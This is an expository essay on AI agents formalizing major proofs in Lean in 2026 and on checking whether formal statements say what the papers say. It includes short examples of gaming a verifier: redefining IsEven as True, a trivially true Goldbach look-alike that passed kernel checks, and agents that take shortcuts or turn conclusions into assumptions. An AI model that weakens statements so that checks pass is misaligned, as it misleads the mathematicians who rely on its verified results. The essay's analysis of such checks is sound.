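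The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) aims to construct the groups in Lean and describes a public collection with checked certificates for 14 sporadic groups. Constructing the groups does not prove that the list is complete, and much of the difficulty lies in that proof.

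Ronald Solomon, who worked on the original proof, told the magazine Plus that chemists would not be embarrassed if somebody discovered a new element, because they never claimed to have proved their list complete. If somebody found another finite simple group, he said, "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed".

The proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They wrote for different purposes over several decades and didn't always use the same definitions. Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but one large case, the quasithin groups, still lacked a proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't supply one until 2004, in 1,221 pages. Koichiro Harada and Solomon later filled another omission. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had begun writing a more unified proof in the 1980s, and that work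 is still unfinished. A mathematician could vouch for some of the articles and trust the rest, but probably nobody had checked them all.

### FormaTheoria and Axiom

A team at Tsinghua University was the first to report large-scale progress on this proof with AI agents. Its system, FormaTheoria, starts with a theorem from the literature. Whenever a proof depends on a result that isn't in Lean, agents look for a source, translate the result and prove it, which often reveals more missing results. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the work took from January 22 to August 2, 2026, and used 15 books and papers totaling 1,037 pages.

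In those months the agents proved four theorems, beginning with the Feit–Thompson theorem. It implies that every non-cyclic finite simple group has even order and therefore contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. The other three, Glauberman's Z* theorem, the Brauer–Suzuki theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, are results about a group's structure that rely on its involutions.

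*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 994,000 lines. Half of the definitions and theorems depend on a chain of at most two others within the project, but the longest chain has 458 links. One task ran for more than nine days, and the system had to summarize the agent's history 606 times.

Combining sources caused problems even when each was correct. The two main books on the Feit–Thompson theorem define one type of subgroup differently. One requires every complement (a kind of matching subgroup) to have a certain property, while the other requires this of at least one. The definitions are equivalent by a standard theorem, so the agents proved a lemma connecting them. The earlier Rocq formalization instead used one of the definitions throughout.

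Using a theorem later could also reveal a bad translation. In one case, the agents had put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, so the proof was trivial. They noticed only when they tried to apply the theorem and found that they first had to prove those conclusions. Tau Ceti's organizers count on later use to expose bad definitions.

When 韩's article appeared on September 3, Yuan Zhou of the Tsinghua team still thought that a formalization of the full classification was a very long way off. Axiom announced such a formalization on October 26, less than eight weeks later. Its announcement, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, gives a total of 43.1 million lines.

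According to 虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The first agents started on October 2. Lead agents broke down difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. The code grew so fast that rechecking it became a bottleneck, so engineers built a system to share compiled results between machines. By October 10 the agents had proved that the Monster is simple.

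People did more here than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) lists 31 contributors and 715 papers and books, and includes the blueprint given to the agents at the start. Even so, the project took little human work by earlier standards. At the old estimate of a week per page, 15,000 pages would take about 300 work-years. If all 31 contributors had worked on every one of the 24 days, they would have put in about three work-years, not counting any preparation.

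The difference between seven months and 24 days exaggerates Axiom's advantage over the Tsinghua team. FormaTheoria started in January, when models were weaker, and its agents had to find many of their sources along the way. Axiom had more engineers and began with a plan for the entire proof. Both projects' agents wrote far more code per published page than the people who formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem in Rocq, who needed fewer than 200 lines a page, besides their general libraries. Axiom's agents wrote almost 2,900 lines a page, and FormaTheoria's wrote about 1,450 lines a page for one of the Feit–Thompson books and 3,560 for the other.

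Lean also doesn't check whether Axiom stated the classification correctly. That is harder to verify than the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the classification's list contains many complicated groups.

### Errors in the published proofs

Both teams found errors, and most were small. FormaTheoria found one of them in a well-known textbook by Bertram Huppert, in a theorem that lists the subgroups of PSL₂(q). PSL₂(q) is a group of Lie type made from two-by-two matrices over a number system with q = pᶠ elements, where p is prime. Some of the subgroups combine a group of order pᵐ with a cyclic group of order t. In the book, t must divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, where d is 2 if p is odd. The d is in the wrong place, and t should instead divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

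When p = 3, f = 2 and m = 1, the printed version requires t to divide both 1 and 8, so t can only be 1. The correct version requires t to divide both 2 and 4, so t can also be 2. PSL₂(9) has a subgroup of this kind with 3 × 2 = 6 elements, so the printed list is incomplete. FormaTheoria's agents found counterexamples and reported the problem, and people worked out the correction.

In another case the agents got stuck because a definition in both of the main books on the Feit–Thompson theorem has M where it should have H. Human readers can easily overlook this mistake, or correct it without noticing, because they know what the author meant. One lemma in the second book also omits the condition that a certain number is odd, although the number is odd wherever the author uses the lemma. Errors like these can mislead someone who takes a result from a book without reading the surrounding text,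 but they don't threaten the main theorem.

Axiom's agents found typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, along with 34 departures from the published proof that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lists the simple groups that can lead to a normal subgroup of odd order, larger than 1, in the centralizer of an involution. For example, swapping the first two of five cards is an involution. Its centralizer consists of the 2 × 6 = 12 rearrangements that commute with it, which are those that don't mix the first two cards with the last three. The three ways of cycling the last three cards form a normal subgroup of order 3, which can be used to break the centralizer down into smaller groups.

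Axiom had planned to follow a proof that John Walter published in 1986. According to 虎嗅, Walter claims in part of that proof that a family of groups is closed under a certain operation, meaning that the operation never takes a group in the family to one outside it. The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49). The operation takes it to a group that the family excludes because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

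Axiom could have used an argument from the newer, second-generation proof, but that would have required many results that its agents had not formalized. The team consulted Lyons and Solomon, and they found a different route based on ideas that Solomon published in 1976. This route needed a new theorem, which Axiom calls "Preservation of simple tops". Axiom's agents proved it and used it to derive the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

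As Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem was therefore true although its published proof was wrong. Specialists already had another approach and could suggest a repair quickly, so 虎嗅 exaggerates when it writes as if the whole classification had been in danger of collapse. But a reader in 1986 who accepted the classification in the belief that every part had a correct published proof would have been wrong about the proofs.

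These results support the view that experts are usually right about their most important theorems. Thirty-four noteworthy departures in 15,000 pages is about one for every 440 pages, and none of them changed the list of groups. The Flyspeck project found a similar pattern in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2024 mathematicians also found and fixed an error in a 60-year-old proof that Buzzard's project drew on, according to a New Scientist article shared by Wheeler (2024).

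The same rate cannot be assumed for all of mathematics. Hundreds of people have used and tested the classification for decades, and when one argument failed, experts knew enough to find another. If a paper has few readers, there may be nobody who knows enough to fix an error in it. One of the seven results that Theo formalized, from a recent computer science conference, had a gap that nobody has yet repaired. Seven papers are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and the systems' developers did not choose them at random.

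The counts probably also miss some errors, because the finished code doesn't show where an agent worked around a faulty step. Nie and colleagues found several of their examples only by reading old logs, and they warn that they may have missed others. An agent that proves only a special case, as Anthropic's agents often did, can also miss an error that affects the general theorem.

Finding an error doesn't correct the papers that depend on it. In a thread that Breitner started in February 2026, one Lean user described a correction that had left some results in a paper without complete proofs. The paper had more than 100 citations, and the user wondered whose job it was to check the work that cited it. Ruben Van de Velde replied, "I fear 'nobody'". Buzzard added that one senior mathematician in his field usually put the errata for each paper at the end of the next.

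Axiom has promised to publish its full list of errata, which would at least put the corrections to this proof in one place. When someone corrects a false theorem in Lean, they can recompile the project to find every proof that the correction breaks. With ordinary papers, someone has to look for those proofs by checking the papers that cite the theorem.

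## Autumn 2026: whether the formal statement says what the paper says

Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it was clear which theorem Anthropic's agents had proved. Two releases from OpenAI that autumn were harder to interpret. In September the company published a proof, with Lean code, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In October it released 722 papers at once, a little under half of them with Lean code.

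### Four questions about a Lean proof

On November 12, on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for anyone who wants to rely on such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it get past the official kernel by exploiting a bug?

Somebody has to answer the first question by reading the formal statement. Buzzard thinks this is usually easy for mathematicians who know Lean. They would notice at once, for example, that his faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zeros.

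The second question can be hard to answer for very long proofs. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a bigger machine.

The third question is about gaps and tricks, such as an extra axiom or an altered definition. Comparator tests for both. For the fourth question, a reader can run current versions of independent kernels, as de Moura advised after the false Collatz proof.

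Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the questions to a small collection. AI models write that website, and in November they examined the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on the axiom `Classical.choice`, which the pages had left off their lists. Nobody had changed those theorems, but the new version of Lean proved a basic fact about numbers differently. The models also corrected thirteen statements that went beyond what the files prove, and listed twenty more for later. Comparing statements turned up more problems than all the automatic checks, but agents did the comparing, so they may have missed some.

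### How Comparator works

Suppose that a stranger offers a proof of `even_add_even`, the theorem about sums of even numbers. The reader first writes a challenge file, which contains the trusted definition and statement, with `sorry` as the proof:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := sorry
```

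The stranger sends this solution:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := trivial
```

The kernel accepts the solution, and its axiom list is empty. The theorem has the right name and the right wording, but under the new definition every number is even, so it is worthless. The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes how the program deals with such files:

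1. It builds the challenge inside a sandbox, which limits the files that the code can change, and exports the result.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It takes everything that the challenge's formal statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, and checks that the solution contains exactly the same thing.
4. It lists the axioms behind the solution's proof and rejects any that the user hasn't permitted.
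5. It sends the whole solution to the official kernel, and to nanoda as well if the user asks.

Comparator rejects the stranger's solution when it finds two different definitions of `IsEven`. The user must not compile the solution before running Comparator, because its code could rewrite the challenge without the user noticing.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and these need a human eye. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true like this:

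```lean
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`. But a solver can define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`, then prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation advises an additional check of every solution to such a challenge.

Comparator also doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. If an AI system writes both the challenge and the solution, the two can match and both state the wrong theorem.

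### OpenAI's 722 papers

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers the company released on October 6 contain 372 families of results. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that each result took the models an average of three hours. The papers name no human authors. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proofs himself.

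Buzzard says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with code. He doesn't explain the difference, but several papers may share a theorem.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company released what it had before some of the formalizations were complete.

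In paper 194, OpenAI claims to prove, without restrictions, a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960. Roughly, Christer Lech conjectured that the multiplicity of a ring, a number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point, never goes down in a certain kind of extension. The theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it isn't Lech's conjecture. The code is in OpenAI's own folder of Comparator challenges, so a reader could run Comparator, see it succeed and still have no formal proof of the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, an idea about describing shapes algebraically, has the same gap.

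OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would hope, since a kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But three cases are weak evidence. If withdrawals were unrelated to Lean code, the chance that all three papers would lack it is 0.55³, or about 17%, and higher if one mistake affected all three. Buzzard adds that for many of the other papers nobody has yet worked through his four questions, although he has no reason to expect a failure.

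Lean users had already found a much worse case in ATLAS, which a group at Meta announced in the spring of 2026. ATLAS translates large parts of 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes users who examined the files. The group reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a statement among them without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry files, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. The group had checked whether its translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI systems.

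A stricter version of this check requires unrelated models to agree. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) accepts a translated statement only if it compiles and one model from OpenAI and one from Google both judge it faithful. The second model can catch errors the first misses, but an unfaithful statement still passes if both miss the same error.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a project that Jared Lichtman launched in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with that goal but are deeply concerned by calls to reach it as quickly as possible. They think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage. ATLAS gives some support to their worry, since anyone who built on its statements would have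 inherited the errors.

### Thousands of lines behind one statement

Checking even a single statement can take an expert a lot of reading. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in Tau Ceti, the library whose code AI systems write. By Buzzard's count, the file imports more than 900 others, with over 250,000 lines in total. A reader needs only about 5,600 of those lines, which contain all the definitions behind the statement. The whole formalization has 43.1 million lines. But the 5,600 lines define all 26 sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture is longer, at over 10,000 lines.

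Buzzard considers Axiom's successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. A proof rules out many mistakes in the statement. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to a certain list. If the definition meant for the Monster actually described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The same is true of the other sporadic groups.

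The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one of the infinite families accidentally included extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list. The theorem would be weaker than the real classification, but the agents could still prove it.

A successful proof is no evidence at all when a mistake makes the statement trivial. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, created such a case on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick can be as short as this:

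```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) (heven : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The last condition therefore means only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3, which add up to 6, satisfy it for every n from 6 upward, including n = 20. Karazoupis submitted a theorem of this kind to Comparator's public website, where it passed all six kernel checks. A separate check of 999,998 even numbers found that 3 and 3 had the right sum for only one of them.

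These two cases differ in how much work the proof took. Agents tend to find shortcuts where they exist, so a 43-million-line proof is good evidence that the statement isn't trivial, though it could still be somewhat weaker than intended. It also helps that mathematicians already knew the classification to be true. When an agent easily proves something experts consider very hard, the statement becomes suspect, as Terence Tao's volunteers found with their explicit estimates about primes.

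### Which Navier–Stokes theorem OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations relate the velocity u of an incompressible fluid to its pressure p:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity of the fluid and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down. Under its official description, a proof of existence has to cover only the case f = 0, while a proof of breakdown can use any smooth force that meets certain conditions. The two breakdown alternatives, (C) and (D), differ in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats periodically.

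OpenAI proved (C) and (D). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the proof took 88 hours and that a second model took 17 more to formalize it. The paper has 166 pages, according to Cook, and the formalization has about 230,000 lines.

Many mathematicians cared most about the equations without a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the forced version as less interesting and probably much easier. In September Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only because of a disputed loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the official problem could not have revealed this difficulty, because the official problem allows the force. In November Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown without a force. It came with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, though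 Alpöge had not yet released the numerical part.

Experts can determine whether OpenAI's formal statements match (C) and (D) by reading them. A commenter on Computational Complexity assumed that somebody had carefully done this by now. But as of September 20, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment, examined its axioms and confirmed the statements.

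### Where the Lean proof departs from the paper

Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection in October. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct, because the code does not follow that proof. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes their objection as one about the formal statement, but their examples come from inside the proof.

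A small example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how a theorem can be true, and proved in Lean, when the written proof is wrong. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, while the supposed factorization gives −1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, much like this one:

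```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Bastounis and colleagues examine two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), where N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂ is the derivative in a slanted direction. OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

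Both numbers come from a short calculation. Write F as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation divides each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge the coefficient by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, again ignoring constants. On the other hand, if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). The terms of the sum for φ are therefore at most about

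|k| · |k|^m / |k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³.

The number of frequencies with |k| close to r is roughly proportional to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives, so the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴ and the sum converges more easily.

The calculation supports the stronger bound, so this mismatch doesn't indicate an error in the paper. The main theorem is also unaffected, because the Lean proof succeeds with the weaker bound. The mismatch matters little in practice, though a mathematician who needs the bound with m + 4 has to rely on the written proof.

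The other mismatch is larger. In a lemma showing that two solutions must have the same velocity, OpenAI bounds a pressure term near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

The arguments also differ. Both use Riesz transforms, which are standard operators in Fourier analysis. The written proof cites a textbook theorem about how they act on functions for which |f|^(3/2) has a finite integral. The Lean proof uses the corresponding fact only for functions where |f|² has a finite integral, which is much easier to prove, and then applies an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative. The agents probably took this route to avoid formalizing the textbook theorem.

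GPT-6 Astra also reported each mismatch after about three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper and the code by hand, which was slow. They suspect there are more mismatches, and they consider substantial ones very likely in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They also argue that translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the new text with both the code and the paper.

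OpenAI describes the repository fairly carefully, as "formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers. This is a weaker claim than saying that the code translates their proofs. The mismatches are a reason not to treat the Lean check as a referee's report on the paper, but they don't contradict OpenAI's description.

Bastounis and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they write that a reader learns nothing about a written proof from a correct formal one. That is true in the cubic polynomial example, where the written proof has only one real step, which is wrong. But when a long Lean proof follows many of a paper's lemmas, some of them in slightly weaker forms, each confirmed lemma leaves one fewer place for a serious error. Two mismatches in 166 pages don't show how closely the rest of the code follows the paper.

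The distinction matters more when the Lean proof comes before a readable one. Computational Complexity notes that the Navier–Stokes researchers used Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster, working with Alpöge on related problems, held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished. The kernel doesn't check an explanation written afterward, and an error there can mislead people who learn from it.

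### Does uncomputability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is easy, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.

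Take p = x + y − n. Every n has the solution x = n and y = 0, so no n has the required property and r is undefined. A Lean version compiles anyway:

```lean
noncomputable def n_e : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r_e : Rat := 1 / (n_e + 1)

theorem square : (r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2 * r_e + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` gives the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so in the Lean version n is 0, r is 1, and the theorem is true. The translation isn't faithful, because the original definition gives n no value.

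To avoid this mistake for every polynomial, a translator would have to decide whether a suitable n exists, which no program can do in general. The negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no program can decide in general whether even one such equation has a solution in natural numbers. Deciding whether some equation in an infinite family has no solution is harder still. With nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops) could not do it in general. Bastounis and colleagues argue that more complicated texts can make the problem arbitrarily hard.

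This result concerns a single procedure that has to be right about every possible text, so it doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. No program can decide for every program whether it stops, but a programmer can easily see that a loop counting from 1 to 10 does. To check OpenAI's version of (C), experts have to compare a limited number of definitions with a short official text, and the uncomputability argument gives no reason to expect them to fail.

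A translator can also decline to answer. If it accepts a definition such as that of n only after proving that the number exists, it avoids this mistake but must leave some good texts untranslated. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a faithful translator must refuse some texts.

The number of statements to check is a more immediate problem than uncomputability. Experts have a strong reason to read the formal version of a famous problem such as Navier–Stokes, but ATLAS contains 45,000 declarations, and language models did most of the checking for meaning.

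## November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and trust before understanding

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument.

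The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups translated proofs that specialists had studied for decades. Nobody had refereed Alpöge's proof, so the Lean check was almost the only reason to believe it.

### What the theorem says about primes

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function ζ(s) has real part 1/2. These zeros determine the error in the prime number theorem. Each contributes a term to the weighted prime count ψ(x), and the term's size depends on x raised to the power of the zero's real part. If the hypothesis is true, the error in ψ(x) is at most a constant multiple of √x(log x)². For x = 10^100, ignoring the constant, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ times x. The strong prime number theorem, which Gauss formalized in 2025, gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ times x under similar assumptions about the constants.

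Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the same kind of result for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …. These functions have the form χ(1) + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + …, where χ is a character, a repeating pattern of numbers with χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n).

### Reading the formal statement

Alpöge did not need to write a formal statement of the hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. With its conditions slightly rearranged, it amounts to this:

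```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here `ℂ` stands for the complex numbers and `s.re` for the real part of s. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. *The Twenty Lines*, an Artificial Wasteland piece written by AI models, removes each condition in turn and uses Lean to prove what changes.

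The statement is false without the condition on negative even numbers, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial. The code has k + 1 because k can be 0.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function goes to infinity. A function in Lean needs a value even there. Mathlib's construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the function's value at s = 1 is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. David Loeffler, who wrote this part of Mathlib with Michael Stoll, first announced the formal statement without the condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the hypothesis would have been false in Lean for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value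 isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent.

The conclusion compares `1 / 2` with a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division and gets one half. In Jason Rute's example from 2025, the same expression meant 0.

The remaining part is `riemannZeta`, whose definition depends on a lot of other code. A reader can avoid reading most of that code by relying on two facts Mathlib proves about the function. It equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, any two functions with both properties agree everywhere except possibly at 1, so `riemannZeta` must match the Riemann zeta function everywhere else.

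Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis also predates Alpöge's proof, and experts had already examined it for unrelated reasons, so nobody could have weakened it to make the proof easier. The main doubt people had about OpenAI's October papers therefore doesn't apply here.

The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions don't have this advantage, because they came with the proof. One of them amounts to this:

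```lean
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (q : ℕ) [NeZero q] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ q) (s : ℂ),
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 →
      0 < s.re ∧ s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

If the first inequality allowed a real part of 0, the statement would be false. For example, the character that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones has the L-function 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals (1 − 2^(−s))ζ(s). The first factor is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, or about 9.06i, and at every integer multiple of that number, so the L-function has infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

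Another of the three statements covers only primitive characters, whose patterns don't come from a shorter one. This restriction excludes the column but not every zero with real part 0. For example, the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, which repeats every five numbers, is primitive, and its L-function at 0 equals −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0. Both statements therefore need the strict inequality, and both match what mathematicians mean by the generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions.

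### A day of checks

The communities based their certificate on the four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier. Mathlib's experts had already answered the first, whether the statement is right. Many people, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, worked on the others. The table gives the results Sutherland had posted by 22:05 UTC on November 20. A module is a single Lean file.

| Check | What it can expose | Result (times in UTC) |
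|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | broken or missing files | no errors, 16:43 |
| Compare Mathlib's compiled files with the official ones | altered definitions | all 8,322 identical |
| List the axioms | a hidden `sorry` or extra assumption | only the three standard axioms |
| Run every module through the official kernel again | proofs that had bypassed the kernel | all accepted, about 18:17 |
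| Run nanoda on the exported proof | bugs in the official kernel | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | the same, and contradictions in Lean's logic | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on every module | bugs in the official kernel | all accepted, about 21:55 |

The exported proof is a text file of 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times the size of Mathlib's export. A kernel reads the file as data and never runs code from the Lean source, so malicious code in the source could not interfere with the check. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check the proof, and Comparator needs about 100.

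The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the types in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem was evidence against the proof. But Breitner had only recently created con-leche, and without the newer version, the kernels with a proof of their own consistency could not have checked the proof that day.

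To confirm which theorem the library proves, community members wrote a short file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and a comparison tool in con-leche, found that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. By the time the Lean and Mathlib communities published the certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the library and produced the same export file. A random hardware fault is very unlikely to have affected all of them in the same way.

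Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also used it when he repeated them at the University of Waterloo from Alpöge's original files. Claude had helped to produce the proof, so a suspicious reader might not want to rely on either report. However, the verdict comes from the kernels, not from Claude's opinion, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both published what anyone needs to repeat the checks without an AI system.

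### What people understood at first

On the day of the release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first, on how solutions of the Euler equations can break down, had a readable proof as well as a Lean version. The second, the unforced Navier–Stokes result, had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper paper. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean. From a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Filippo Nuccio had a similar impression, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

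Readers could describe the general route within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into a hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns sums over primes similar to

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

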